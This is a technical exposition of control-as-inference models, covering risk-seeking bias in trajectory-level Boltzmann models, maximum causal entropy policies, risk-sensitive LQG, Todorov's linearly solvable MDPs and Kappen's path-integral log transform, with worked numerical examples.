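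The optimism arises because the trajectory distribution minimizes $\mathbb{E}_q[C] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0)$ over all distributions $q$, including those that change the noise. The KL divergence splits into a part for the controls and a part for the state transitions, so the person in this model can replace the true distribution of outcomes with a better one, at a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of divergence. For the commuter, making sure that the bridge is down adds a penalty of $\lambda \log 2$, or 3.5 minutes, which accounts for the 23.5. Levine also attributes the optimism to treating the agent as having some control over the dynamics, with a penalty for using it.

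### The linear-quadratic case

With linear dynamics and quadratic costs we can calculate the effect exactly. Suppose $V_{t+1}(x) = \tfrac12 x^\top P x + k$, and let $y = Ax + Bu$ be the average next state. We need the average of $\exp(-(y+w)^\top P (y+w)/2\lambda)$ over the noise. The function $\exp(-x^\top P x/2\lambda)$ has the shape of a Gaussian with covariance $\lambda P^{-1}$. Averaging it over independent Gaussian noise gives another Gaussian shape, and the covariances add to $\lambda P^{-1} + W$. Taking logarithms,

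$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}\left[\exp(-V_{t+1}(y+w)/\lambda)\right] = \tfrac12 y^\top \tilde P y + \text{constant}, \qquad \tilde P = \left(P^{-1} + W/\lambda\right)^{-1}.$$

If $P$ has no inverse, we can use the equivalent form $\tilde P = P(I + WP/\lambda)^{-1}$. *Regret Bounds for Episodic Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) evaluates the same integral for noise with unit covariance and a general risk parameter $\gamma$, which is $-1/\lambda$ in our case.

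The rest of the derivation goes through as before, with $\tilde P$ in place of $P_{t+1}$:

$$\pi_t(u \mid x) = \mathcal{N}\!\left(-\tilde K_t x,\; \lambda \tilde M_t^{-1}\right), \qquad \tilde M_t = R + B^\top \tilde P B, \qquad \tilde K_t = \tilde M_t^{-1} B^\top \tilde P A.$$

The same substitution in the Riccati recursion gives $P_t$. Since $\tilde P$ is never larger than $P$, the model underestimates the cost of ending up in a bad state. When the state and control are single numbers, the gain always shrinks.

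For one movement with $x' = x + u + w$, a final cost of $\tfrac12 x'^2$, a control cost of $\tfrac12 u^2$ and $\lambda = W = 1$, we get $P = 1$ and $\tilde P = \tfrac12$. Replacing $P$ with $\tilde P$ lowers the gain from $1/2$ to $1/3$ and raises the policy's variance from $1/2$ to $2/3$.

These are the gain and variance of the first movement in the earlier two-movement example, because multiplying by the noise density adds $\lambda w^2/(2W) = \tfrac12 w^2$ to the cost. The total is then $\tfrac12(u^2 + w^2 + (x+u+w)^2)$, the same as if the person made a second movement $w$. In the model, a person who starts one unit from the target covers a third of the distance and the noise covers another third, on average. Real noise averages zero, so someone who follows this policy stops two thirds of a unit short on average. With a gain of $1/2$, they would stop half a unit short.

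Unlike with deterministic dynamics, the average movement now depends on the temperature. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the gain in this example is only $1/12$, and it goes to zero as $\lambda$ does. Lowering the temperature therefore doesn't bring the model closer to optimal control, because it reduces the penalty on unlikely noise relative to the penalty on effort. At low enough temperatures, the person does almost nothing and the correction comes from the noise. The effect persists in long tasks. In the example with a running cost, where the person corrected about 62% of their distance from the target at each step, process noise with $\lambda = W = 1$ reduces the correction to 37%.

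### Risk-seeking control

Control theorists had studied this feedback rule long before anyone used it to model inference. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, replaced the expected cost with the expected value of an exponential of the cost. A common modern form of the criterion is

$$J_\eta = \frac{1}{\eta}\log \mathbb{E}[\exp(\eta C)] \approx \mathbb{E}[C] + \frac{\eta}{2}\mathrm{Var}[C],$$

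where the approximation holds for small $\eta$. A positive $\eta$ penalizes variable costs and describes risk aversion, while a negative $\eta$ favors them. In the linear-quadratic case with Gaussian noise, the same integral as before gives a next-step matrix of $(P^{-1} - \eta W)^{-1}$. Setting $\eta = -1/\lambda$ turns this into $\tilde P$. The average control of the trajectory model is therefore that of a risk-seeking controller.

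Jacobson found that the best control is still linear in the state but depends on the covariance of the noise. This breaks certainty equivalence, the principle that one can plan as though the noise were absent. He also showed that the controllers solve deterministic games, one cooperative and one noncooperative. The calculation with the noise as a second movement is a small instance of the cooperative game, where the noise acts like a partner who shares the person's costs. Whittle (1981) generalized the results to settings where the controller must estimate the state, and showed that a modified form of certainty equivalence survives. (In his notation $-\theta$ measures risk aversion.)

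The risk-averse version stops working when the noise is too large for the chosen degree of risk aversion. In the one-movement example, $\eta = 1/2$ raises the gain to $2/3$, but at $\eta = 1$ the expected exponential is infinite whatever the person does. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) gives the general condition under which this version works. The optimistic version has no such limit, so a modeler who uses it by mistake gets a plausible answer at any noise level.

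Unlike Jacobson's controllers, a Boltzmann policy randomizes. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, obtain randomized policies by adding $\lambda \log \pi$ to the cost inside the exponential (they set $\lambda = 1$). The trajectory model's policy is then the limit of the optimal policies as $\eta$ falls to $-1/\lambda$. They need a limit because at exactly $-1/\lambda$ the policy cancels out of the criterion, so every policy that gives some probability to all controls gets the same score. They also confirm that in the linear-quadratic case the average control equals that of the classical risk-sensitive controller.

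Two results suggest that optimism can hurt performance in practice. Ito and Kashima trained controllers for a simulated pendulum at several values of $\eta$, then lengthened the pendulum by 25% and 50% without retraining. Costs rose more for the more risk-seeking controllers, but this is weak evidence because they tested only one selected controller per value of $\eta$. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) studies an exploration problem in which hidden values drift and rewards are noisy readings of them. An agent built on the exponential form did substantially worse than one that never explored, and the gap was widest when strong drift kept renewing the uncertainty.

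### Holding the noise fixed

The remedy is to let the person choose the policy and nothing else. We restrict the minimization to distributions of the form

$$q(\tau) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, u_t)\, \pi_t(u_t \mid x_t),$$

with the true dynamics $p$. The dynamics then cancel from the KL divergence, and what remains is the expected cost minus $\lambda$ times the entropy of the actions. The minimizer is the maximum causal entropy policy. Its recursion gives each control the score

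$$c(x,u) + \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(x')]$$

and applies the exponential rule to these scores. As Levine explains, the result is the closest match to the trajectory distribution, as measured by the KL divergence from $q$, among those that a person could produce by changing only their policy.

The commuter's shortcut now counts as a 50-minute route, and they take it 1.8% of the time instead of 79%.

Ziebart and colleagues derived this policy in 2010 by maximizing causal entropy, which conditions each action only on what the person has seen so far. Their 2008 model, when applied to random dynamics, takes the exponential before averaging over future states, which gives good states extra weight. They also prove that, given the known dynamics and the observed averages, the causal version has the smallest possible worst-case log loss (the negative log-probability of what the person actually did) when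 predicting actions one at a time. *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013) describes the general task as estimating an unknown process from its interaction with a known one. Here the unknown process is the person's policy and the known one is the dynamics, so the modeler has no reason to change the noise distribution.

In the linear-quadratic case the correction is simple. The noise has mean zero, so the cross term vanishes and

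$$\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(y+w)] = \tfrac12 y^\top P y + \tfrac12 \mathrm{tr}(PW) + k.$$

The trace, the sum of the diagonal entries of $PW$, does not depend on the control. Process noise therefore adds $\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(P_{t+1}W)$ to the constant in the cost-to-go at each step and leaves $P_t$, the gains and the policy covariance unchanged. In the one-movement example it adds $\tfrac12$. Ziebart and colleagues give this solution for Gaussian noise, and the ordinary optimal controller has the same property. *iRiSC* (2021), which presents a method for risk-sensitive control of nonlinear systems, describes this property as the main result of linear-quadratic-Gaussian control theory.

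The argument uses only the mean and covariance of the noise, so the noise need not be Gaussian. *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* also proves its result for infinite-horizon tasks without assuming Gaussian noise. The formula for $\tilde P$, however, relies on the noise being Gaussian.

Even with the noise held fixed, it is a mistake to use the entropy of the whole trajectory instead of the entropy of the actions. Gleave and Toyer show that the two differ by the entropy of the state transitions, so maximizing the trajectory's entropy favors actions with unpredictable outcomes. The lift bridge would get a bonus of $5\log 2$, or 3.5 minutes, only for its unpredictability. In a linear system with additive noise, the choice of entropy makes no difference, because the transition entropy is the same for every control.

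### When the two versions agree

With deterministic dynamics the two models coincide, because each action has only one possible outcome and there is nothing to be optimistic about. Ito and Kashima prove the stronger result that, in this case, the maximum entropy policy is optimal under their criterion for every nonzero $\eta$ above $-1/\lambda$, whether the criterion is risk-seeking or risk-averse. The cancellation in the linear-quadratic derivation explains why. Under this policy, $C + \lambda\log\pi$ equals $V_0(x_0)$ along every trajectory, so it has no variance. The randomness in the person's own choices therefore doesn't make them risk-seeking.

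The versions also nearly agree when $WP/\lambda$ is small, which means that the noise adds little cost compared with the temperature. In the one-movement example with $\lambda = 1$, they separate as follows:

| Noise variance $W$ | Causal gain | Causal policy variance | Trajectory gain | Trajectory policy variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
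| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/5 | 4/5 |

For discrete choices the disagreement can be much larger, as with the bridge. Gleave and Toyer give a starker case, simplified from Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). A long route leads to a certain reward of 1, while a shortcut leads to a reward of 1 or $-100$ with equal probability. They note that the trajectory model favors the shortcut if the person discounts delayed rewards heavily enough. Even without discounting, at a temperature of one, it gives the shortcut a probability of one third, while the causal model gives it a probability of about $10^{-22}$.

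### Mistaking risk attitude for preference

The choice of version matters most when a modeler works backward from behavior to costs. Suppose a risk-neutral person follows the causal policy in the one-movement example, with $W = 1/2$. Their gain and policy variance are both $1/2$. A modeler who fits the trajectory model, with the effort weight fixed at 1, needs $\tilde P = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$ to match these values. That requires $P^{-1} = 1 - W = 1/2$, so the modeler concludes that the accuracy weight is 2, although the true weight is 1. At $W = 1$ the estimate is infinite, and for $W > 1$ no positive weight fits.

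The opposite mistake, fitting the causal model to an optimistic person, is harder to notice. If the person is optimistic, with an accuracy weight of 1 and $W = 1$, their gain is $1/3$ and their variance is $2/3$. The causal model fits both numbers perfectly with an accuracy weight of $1/2$, so the modeler would report that the person doesn't care much about hitting the target, when they are actually counting on luck. In the commuter example, a modeler who saw the commuter take the shortcut 79% of the time and assumed risk neutrality would infer that the shortcut had some attraction worth 26.5 minutes, such as a pleasant view.

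Mistaken beliefs are another possible explanation. A risk-neutral commuter who thought the bridge was down on 94% of days would also take the shortcut 79% of the time. Route frequencies alone can't distinguish this mistake from risk seeking or a preference for the view.

The relation between gain and variance doesn't distinguish the two models either, since the variance is $\lambda(1-K)/R$ in both. To tell them apart, an experimenter can increase the noise while keeping the costs the same and giving the person time to learn the new noise level. A risk-neutral person's gain should stay the same, an optimist's should fall and a risk-averse person's should rise. Experiments on risk sensitivity in human movement use this comparison.

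## When does the planning equation become linear?

In the bridge example, the trajectory model went wrong because it let the commuter accept a penalty to change the odds that the bridge was down. In other tasks, people do change the odds of what happens next. Someone strolling through a park without a plan turns left or right more or less at random, but someone who wants to leave turns toward the exit more often. Todorov's 2006 paper *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* proposed defining control as changing these odds, and showed that the planning equation then becomes linear.

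In an ordinary Markov decision process, the person picks an action from a list, and the action determines the probabilities of the next state. The cost-to-go satisfies

$$V(x) = \min_a \left\{ c(x,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(x') \mid x, a] \right\}.$$

The minimum makes this equation nonlinear, and solving it usually means searching through the actions in every state, over and over.

A linearly solvable Markov decision process (LMDP) has no list of actions. It has passive dynamics $p(x' \mid x)$, which describe how the state would move at random if the person exerted no control. The person replaces them with any transition probabilities $u(x' \mid x)$ they like, and pays

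$$q(x) + \mathrm{KL}\big(u(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The state cost $q(x)$ can be any function. We set $\lambda = 1$ for now, so all costs are in units of KL divergence. For any other temperature, divide the state costs by $\lambda$. The divergence is infinite if $u$ allows a transition that $p$ rules out, so the person can't jump straight to the goal.

*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) illustrates the trade-off with a coin. Heads costs 1, tails costs nothing, and the passive coin is fair. Leaving the coin alone costs 0.5 on average, and making it always land tails costs $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The best choice is to bias the coin so that heads has probability 0.27, at a total cost of 0.38.

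In the 2006 paper, the KL cost is interpreted as a set of prices. The person agrees to a price of $\log(u/p)$ for each possible outcome, then pays the price of whichever outcome occurs. With the optimal coin, the total is 0.38 whichever side lands. Tails costs 0.38, while heads has a negative price, so the person gets 0.62 back and pays the state cost of 1.

### Deriving the linear equation

The cost-to-go in an LMDP satisfies

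$$V(x) = q(x) + \min_u \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim u}\left[\log\frac{u(x' \mid x)}{p(x' \mid x)} + V(x')\right].$$

Define the desirability of a state as $z(x) = \exp(-V(x))$, which is large where the remaining cost is small. Since $V(x') = -\log z(x')$, the bracket equals $\log\frac{u}{p\,z}$. This looks like the inside of a KL divergence, except that $p(x' \mid x)z(x')$ does not sum to one over the next states. Its sum is the average desirability under the passive dynamics,

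$$\mathbb{E}_p[z(x')] = \sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x)\, z(x').$$

Multiplying and dividing by this sum gives

$$\mathbb{E}_u\left[\log\frac{u}{p\,z}\right] = \mathrm{KL}\left(u \,\Big\|\, \frac{p\,z}{\mathbb{E}_p[z]}\right) - \log \mathbb{E}_p[z].$$

Only the divergence depends on $u$, and it is zero when its two arguments are equal. The optimal choice is therefore

$$u^*(x' \mid x) = \frac{p(x' \mid x)\, z(x')}{\mathbb{E}_p[z(x')]}.$$

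The person multiplies the passive probability of each move by the desirability of where it leads, and renormalizes. What remains of the planning equation is $V(x) = q(x) - \log \mathbb{E}_p[z(x')]$, and exponentiating both sides gives

$$z(x) = \exp(-q(x))\, \mathbb{E}_p[z(x')].$$

The equation no longer contains a minimum, and each desirability is a weighted sum of the others. The derivation uses the same argument as for the Boltzmann distribution over whole trajectories, but applies it to a single step.

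### A chain with two steps

Consider a chain with states A, B and a goal. From A, the passive move is to stay at A or go to B, and from B it is to go back to A or on to the goal, each with probability ½. Every step taken before the goal costs 1, and the goal costs nothing, so its desirability is 1. The linear equation gives

$$z_A = e^{-1}\left(\tfrac12 z_A + \tfrac12 z_B\right), \qquad z_B = e^{-1}\left(\tfrac12 z_A + \tfrac12\right).$$

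The solution is $z_A \approx 0.043$ and $z_B \approx 0.192$. From A, the person moves to B with probability $0.192/(0.043 + 0.192) \approx 0.82$. From B, they move to the goal with probability $1/(1 + 0.043) \approx 0.96$. We can compare the resulting costs with those of two simpler strategies:

| Strategy | Expected cost from A | Expected cost from B |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the passive dynamics | 6 | 4 |
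| Always move toward the goal | 3.39 | 1.69 |
| Optimal | 3.14 | 1.65 |

The optimal person sometimes lingers at A because acting with complete certainty is penalized more than taking an occasional extra step. They control their movements more tightly at B, where mistakes are penalized more heavily.

With many states, the same calculation is one system of linear equations. Policy iteration, a standard method for ordinary decision problems, solves a system of similar size to evaluate the current policy, then improves the policy and repeats. Todorov describes solving an LMDP as half a step of policy iteration. One can also solve for $z$ by starting with a guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation.

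### The distribution over paths

The optimal policy and the linear equation combine into

$$u^*(x' \mid x) = \exp(-q(x))\, p(x' \mid x)\, \frac{z(x')}{z(x)}.$$

When we multiply these probabilities along a path, the intermediate desirabilities cancel, as the cost-to-go terms did in the Gaussian case. If the path ends at $x_T$, where $z(x_T) = \exp(-q(x_T))$, what is left is

$$P^*(x_1, \dots, x_T \mid x_0) = \frac{p(x_1, \dots, x_T \mid x_0)\, \exp\left(-\sum_{t=0}^{T} q(x_t)\right)}{z(x_0)}.$$

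An LMDP is therefore an exact Boltzmann trajectory model with the passive dynamics as its reference and $z(x_0)$ as its normalizer. In the chain, the direct path from A has passive probability ¼ and a state cost of 2. Its probability under the model is $\tfrac14 e^{-2}/0.043 \approx 0.78$, which matches $0.82 \times 0.96$.

When the dynamics are random, the trajectory model and the best achievable policy usually differ. They agree here because the person can reshape every transition. The modeler must therefore include in $p$ only randomness that the person can influence.

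The formula for path probabilities also lets us find the most likely path without computing the policy. For a known start, $z(x_0)$ is a constant, so the most likely path minimizes the sum of $q(x_t) - \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t)$. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) point out in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* that this is an ordinary deterministic planning problem, in which moves that are less likely under $p$ add more to the sum.

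Since the probabilities must add to one, $z(x_0)$ is also the average of $\exp(-\sum q)$ over passive paths. Someone who wanders without a goal therefore collects the data they need to plan well later. In Todorov's Z-learning, each move from $x$ to $x'$ shifts the current estimate of $z(x)$ toward $\exp(-q(x))\,z(x')$. Q-learning, a standard method, instead learns a value for every pair of state and action. In Todorov's 2006 simulations, Z-learning did as well as Q-learning on a small grid and better on a larger one.

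In LMDPs, places from which many routes lead to the goal are also more attractive. Suppose two junctions are each one step from safety and each has two exits. If both exits of the first are safe, the person can leave at random, with no control cost. If only one exit of the second is safe and the other is disastrous, avoiding the bad one has a control cost of $\log 2$. Todorov calls this a preference for error tolerance, and it seems reasonable to expect of people. But it depends on how the modeler represents the exits, since dividing the safe exit into two identical ones raises its share of a uniform passive distribution from 1/2 to 2/3 and makes the junction more attractive.

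### Endless tasks, discounting and risk

Some tasks have no goal state, and the person tries to keep the average cost per step low. The equation then becomes

$$e^{-c}\, z(x) = \exp(-q(x))\, \mathbb{E}_p[z(x')],$$

where $c$ is the lowest achievable average cost. This is an eigenvalue problem: $e^{-c}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries $\exp(-q(x))\,p(x' \mid x)$, and $z$ is the matching eigenvector, which is determined only up to a constant factor. If the passive dynamics can eventually lead from every state to every other, Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, show that a unique positive solution exists. For a coin tossed forever the largest eigenvalue is $(1 + e^{-1})/2 \approx 0.68$, so $c \approx 0.38$, the cost of the single toss.

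Discounting breaks the linearity. If each further step multiplies later costs by $\gamma < 1$, the same derivation gives

$$z(x) = \exp(-q(x))\, \mathbb{E}_p[z(x')^\gamma],$$

and the power prevents us from writing $z$ as a weighted sum. Todorov found that repeated substitution still converged quickly, but the results that rely on linearity no longer hold. A common trick is to treat discounting as a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the task ends at each step. That would restore a linear equation, but for a different problem, because the person could then pay to change the chance of ending.

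The planning equation stays linear under one form of risk sensitivity. Dvijotham and Todorov replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, from a family with parameter $\alpha$, and apply an exponential criterion to the total cost. Then $\exp(-(1-\alpha)V)$ satisfies a linear equation for every $\alpha$ except 1, and at $\alpha = 1$ $V$ itself satisfies one. They simulated a point mass on a landscape with a tall, steep hill and a lower, broader one, where higher positions were better and noise could push the mass downhill. The mass spent most of its time on the tall hill with $\alpha = -0.1$ (risk-seeking), most of its time on the broad hill with $\alpha = 0.1$ (risk-averse), and about equal time on both with $\alpha = 0$. Changing $\alpha$ changes the control cost as well as the attitude to risk, so this formulation matches the usual risk-sensitive criterion only in special cases, such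 as Gaussian distributions with equal covariances.

### Mixing solutions

If two functions solve a linear equation, so does any weighted sum of them. Todorov, in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, uses this to build solutions out of other solutions. Take several problems with the same passive dynamics and the same costs along the way, which differ only in their final costs $f_k$ and have desirabilities $z_k$. If a new problem has final cost

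$$f(x) = -\log \sum_k w_k \exp(-f_k(x)),$$

its desirability is $\sum_k w_k z_k(x)$ everywhere. The optimal policy is a mixture of the old ones,

$$u^*(x' \mid x) = \sum_k m_k(x)\, u_k^*(x' \mid x), \qquad m_k(x) = \frac{w_k z_k(x)}{\sum_j w_j z_j(x)}.$$

For example, suppose a corridor has a left exit, two rooms A and B, and a right exit. Each step costs 1, and the passive move goes left or right with equal probability. The desirability of A is 0.190 for someone who must leave by the left exit and 0.035 for someone who must leave by the right exit. If either exit will do, the desirability of A is the sum, 0.225, and the left-exit policy gets a weight of $0.190/0.225 \approx 0.84$. This weight is also the probability that the person leaves by the left exit.

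The new final cost is a soft minimum of the old ones, so it describes someone who wants to achieve any one of several goals. The rule does not cover someone who wants to achieve two goals at once, because their final cost is the sum of the two costs.

The rule gives exact models with several peaks, which a single linear-quadratic model can't provide. Todorov mixes linear-quadratic solutions to handle any final cost that is the negative logarithm of a mixture of Gaussians, such as one that is low at each of two cups on a table. The costs along the way must still be quadratic, so this method can't handle an obstacle in the middle of a room. In a preliminary simulation of a two-joint arm, whose state space he divided into about 20 million discrete states, a mixed policy moved the hand to one of two targets and could switch to the other if something pushed the hand off course.

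### Approximating ordinary decision problems

Most decision problems do have a list of actions with prices attached. To convert one, Todorov looks for a state cost and passive dynamics that make each listed action cost the right amount:

$$q(x) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde p(\cdot \mid x,a) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \tilde c(x,a) \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Here $\tilde p$ and $\tilde c$ are the transition probabilities and costs of the original problem. The equations in each state are linear in $q(x)$ and $\log p(x' \mid x)$. An exact solution exists if the actions' probability vectors are linearly independent and all the actions allow the same next states. One then solves the LMDP and replaces each optimal $u^*$ with the nearest action on the list.

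Suppose one action leads left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, while a second action reverses these probabilities and has a cost one unit higher. The equations then require passive odds of 5.3 to 1 in favor of left, which encode the second action's extra cost as a lower probability of going right. Because these passive dynamics are chosen to encode costs, we shouldn't read them as a description of what anyone does by default.

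Todorov had no bounds on the error, but the approximation was accurate in his early tests. In one, a machine had 100 levels of wear and ran for 50 time steps. Worn machines cost more to run, and the owner chose at each step how much to spend on repairs. The approximate cost-to-go matched the exact one with an $R^2$ of 0.993. The resulting policy was 0.9% worse than optimal, while a random policy was 64% worse. A 2006 test on a grid with obstacles and random costs gave an $R^2$ of 0.986.

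Finding shortest paths requires a different construction, in which the passive dynamics are a random walk on the graph and each step before the destination adds a cost of $\rho$. The control cost of a step can't exceed $-\log$ of the smallest passive probability, so the $\rho$ costs dominate when $\rho$ is large, and $V(x)/\rho$ approaches the number of steps in the shortest path from $x$. In the chain with $\rho = 10$, $V_A/\rho$ is 2.14, which rounds down to the correct length of 2.

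Todorov tried this on a 2003 map of the internet with 190,914 routers and 609,066 links. With $\rho = 40$, rounding down gave the exact distance from every router to the destination, about five times faster than dynamic programming. He did not thoroughly compare the method with dedicated shortest-path algorithms. A much larger $\rho$ would not work, because the desirability of a router 15 steps away is already at most $e^{-600}$, or about $10^{-261}$, and the computer would round a much smaller number to zero.

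### The bridge to the Gaussian case

The linear-quadratic model had an effort cost and an entropy term, and no passive dynamics. It is nevertheless an LMDP. To see this, let $u$ again be a control vector with $m$ components, $\pi(u \mid x)$ any policy, and $g$ the density of $\mathcal{N}(0, \lambda R^{-1})$. Then

$$\log g(u) = -\frac{u^\top R u}{2\lambda} - \kappa, \qquad \kappa = \tfrac12 \log\frac{(2\pi\lambda)^m}{\det R},$$

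where the $\pi$ in $\kappa$ is the number. Substituting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, g) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log \pi] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log g] = -\lambda H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\tfrac12 u^\top R u\right] + \lambda\kappa.$$

Rearranging,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\tfrac12 u^\top R u\right] - \lambda H(\pi) = \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, \lambda R^{-1})\big) - \lambda\kappa.$$

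The constant depends on neither the policy nor the state. Penalizing effort while rewarding entropy is therefore equivalent to penalizing divergence from random controls with covariance $\lambda R^{-1}$. If the dynamics are $x' = Ax + Bu$ and different controls always lead to different next states, the divergence between two control distributions equals the divergence between the next-state distributions they produce. The passive dynamics are then $\mathcal{N}(Ax, \lambda B R^{-1} B^\top)$.

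In the earlier two-movement example, this turns the Riccati recursion into addition. The final desirability, $\exp(-x^2/2\lambda)$, is a bell curve with variance $\lambda$. Each step backward averages it over an independent passive movement, which also has variance $\lambda$. The variances are therefore $\lambda$, $2\lambda$ and $3\lambda$, which correspond to $P = 1$, $1/2$ and $1/3$, as before. At the starting position, one unit from the target, the desirability is $e^{-1/(6\lambda)}/\sqrt3$. This is the old normalizer divided by $2\pi\lambda$, because the reference is now a proper probability distribution.

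Ito and Kashima (2022), in *Kullback-Leibler control for discrete-time nonlinear systems on continuous spaces*, derive the Gaussian policy from the linear equation for any number of steps, assuming $B$ is invertible. The inverse covariance of the random controls replaces the effort weight.

A similar identity holds for discrete actions. Dvijotham and Todorov show that a problem with deterministic dynamics, action costs $c(x,a)$ and an entropy bonus is an LMDP. The passive probability of each action is proportional to $\exp(-c(x,a))$, and the state cost is $-\log\sum_a \exp(-c(x,a))$. A maximum entropy model of routes on a road map is therefore an LMDP, as long as each action leads to a different next state.

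### What linearity costs

The control and the noise must be able to reach the same states. Todorov considers this the more significant restriction, because it excludes disturbances that the person can't produce or oppose. For example, if a gust immediately shifts a cyclist sideways, while the handlebars only change the direction of travel, the model doesn't apply over a single time step.

In continuous spaces, a person may be unable to produce the optimal next-state distribution even when the noise pushes in the same direction as the control. Suppose the passive next state is $\mathcal{N}(x, 1)$ and the final cost is $\tfrac12 x'^2$. The optimal next state is then $\mathcal{N}(x/2, 1/2)$. But if the passive variance comes from a gust that arrives after the person has acted, the next state has a variance of at least 1 whatever they do. Ito and Kashima prove that, for systems with this kind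 of additive noise, a person could follow the optimal policy if they knew the noise before choosing the control. To avoid requiring this knowledge, they make the dynamics deterministic and put the randomness into the reference controls, as in the bridge identity. For suitable systems, the original formulation becomes accurate again as the time step shrinks, which is how the linear equation carries over to continuous time.

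The other restriction is that the size of the passive noise determines the cost of control. Moving the mean of a Gaussian by $d$ without changing its standard deviation $s$ costs $\lambda d^2/(2s^2)$. With $\lambda = 1$, moving a hand 3 centimeters costs 4.5 if its passive standard deviation is 1 centimeter, and 0.5 if it is 3 centimeters. This implies, oddly, that deliberate movement takes less effort for people with shakier hands. Todorov notes that raising the state costs can compensate to some extent. That can restore the balance between effort and accuracy for one person, but a modeler comparing steady and shaky people would have to give them different state costs, even if they want the same things.

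For discrete choices, making sure of a move that has passive probability $p$ incurs a control penalty of $-\log p$. The penalty is 0.69 for a turn the person would take half the time by default and 4.6 for one they would take one time in a hundred, though the second turn may require no more physical effort than the first. If a modeler estimates $p$ from someone's past routes and assigns zero to streets that never appear, the model predicts that the person will never use those streets, however large the reward.

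## How does the linear equation carry over to continuous time and space?

In a linearly solvable problem, the person can choose any distribution for the next state, but if noise arrives after they act, they can only shift its mean. This difference stops mattering as the time step shrinks. Suppose a hand at position $x$ drifts at random with variance $\nu$ per unit time, so that after a short time $dt$ the passive next state is $\mathcal{N}(x, \nu\,dt)$. The ideal person multiplies this distribution by the desirability. Over such a small range, the logarithm of the desirability is almost a straight line, and multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a straight line moves its mean without changing its variance. In the limit, the person can therefore produce the ideal distribution by shifting the mean alone.

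A push at velocity $u$ moves the mean by $u\,dt$. By the earlier formula for shifting a Gaussian, the penalty is $\lambda (u\,dt)^2/(2\nu\,dt) = \tfrac12 (\lambda/\nu)u^2\,dt$, which is an ordinary effort cost with weight $R = \lambda/\nu$.

### The log transform

In general, let the state follow

$$dx = \big(b(x,t) + Bu\big)\,dt + d\xi,$$

where $d\xi$ is Gaussian noise with mean zero and covariance $W\,dt$, independent from one moment to the next. Mathematicians call this a control-affine diffusion. The control enters linearly, but the drift $b$ can be any function. The person pays $q(x,t) + \tfrac12 u^\top R u$ per unit time and a final cost $\phi(x)$ at time $t_f$, and $q$ and $\phi$ can also be any functions.

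Over a short interval, the cost-to-go is the immediate cost plus the expected cost-to-go from the next state. Expanding the latter gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation,

$$-\partial_t V = \min_u\left\{ q + \tfrac12 u^\top R u + (b+Bu)^\top \nabla V + \tfrac12 \mathrm{tr}(W\nabla^2 V)\right\}.$$

The second derivatives appear because the squared noise averages $W\,dt$, which is as large as the other terms. The best control is $u^* = -R^{-1}B^\top\nabla V$, which pushes downhill on the cost-to-go. Substituting it gives

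$$-\partial_t V = q + b^\top\nabla V - \tfrac12 \nabla V^\top BR^{-1}B^\top \nabla V + \tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(W\nabla^2 V).$$

The third term on the right is quadratic in $V$, so the equation is nonlinear. Now write $V = -\lambda\log\psi$, where $\psi$ is the usual symbol for the desirability in continuous time. The quadratic term becomes

$$-\frac{\lambda^2}{2\psi^2}\nabla\psi^\top BR^{-1}B^\top\nabla\psi,$$

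and the second derivative of the logarithm contributes another quadratic term with the opposite sign,

$$+\frac{\lambda}{2\psi^2}\nabla\psi^\top W\nabla\psi.$$

They cancel for every $\psi$ exactly when

$$W = \lambda BR^{-1}B^\top.$$

What remains is linear:

$$-\partial_t\psi = -\frac{q}{\lambda}\psi + b^\top\nabla\psi + \tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(W\nabla^2\psi), \qquad \psi(x,t_f) = \exp(-\phi(x)/\lambda).$$

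This derivation comes from *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (Kappen, 2008), which credits Fleming's 1978 paper on exit probabilities with the first use of the log transform in control theory. Schrödinger had used a similar substitution in the early days of quantum mechanics. Others call the log transform the Hopf–Cole or Cole–Hopf transform.

### What the matching condition requires

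The temperature is no longer a free parameter. In one dimension with $B = 1$, a suitable $\lambda$ always exists and equals $\nu R$, so the noise and the cost of effort determine the temperature. In several dimensions, a suitable $\lambda$ may not exist. Suppose a hand moves in a plane, with four times as much noise variance horizontally as vertically. The condition then requires vertical effort to cost four times as much as horizontal effort. If the two cost the same, the equation stays nonlinear.

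As in the discrete model, noise must also act only where control acts. In Kappen's example, a person controls an object's acceleration, so noise may disturb its velocity but must not shift its position directly. The condition also excludes signal-dependent noise, because $W$ can't depend on $u$, though it may depend on the state. Patil, Duarte and colleagues (2022), in *Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control via Path Integral and Finite Difference Methods*, require only that one constant $\lambda$ satisfies the condition at every state and time. They apply the linear equation to a robot that must avoid obstacles, and add a penalty $\eta$ if it leaves the safe region. The penalty appears only in the boundary condition, $\psi = e^{-\eta/\lambda}$.

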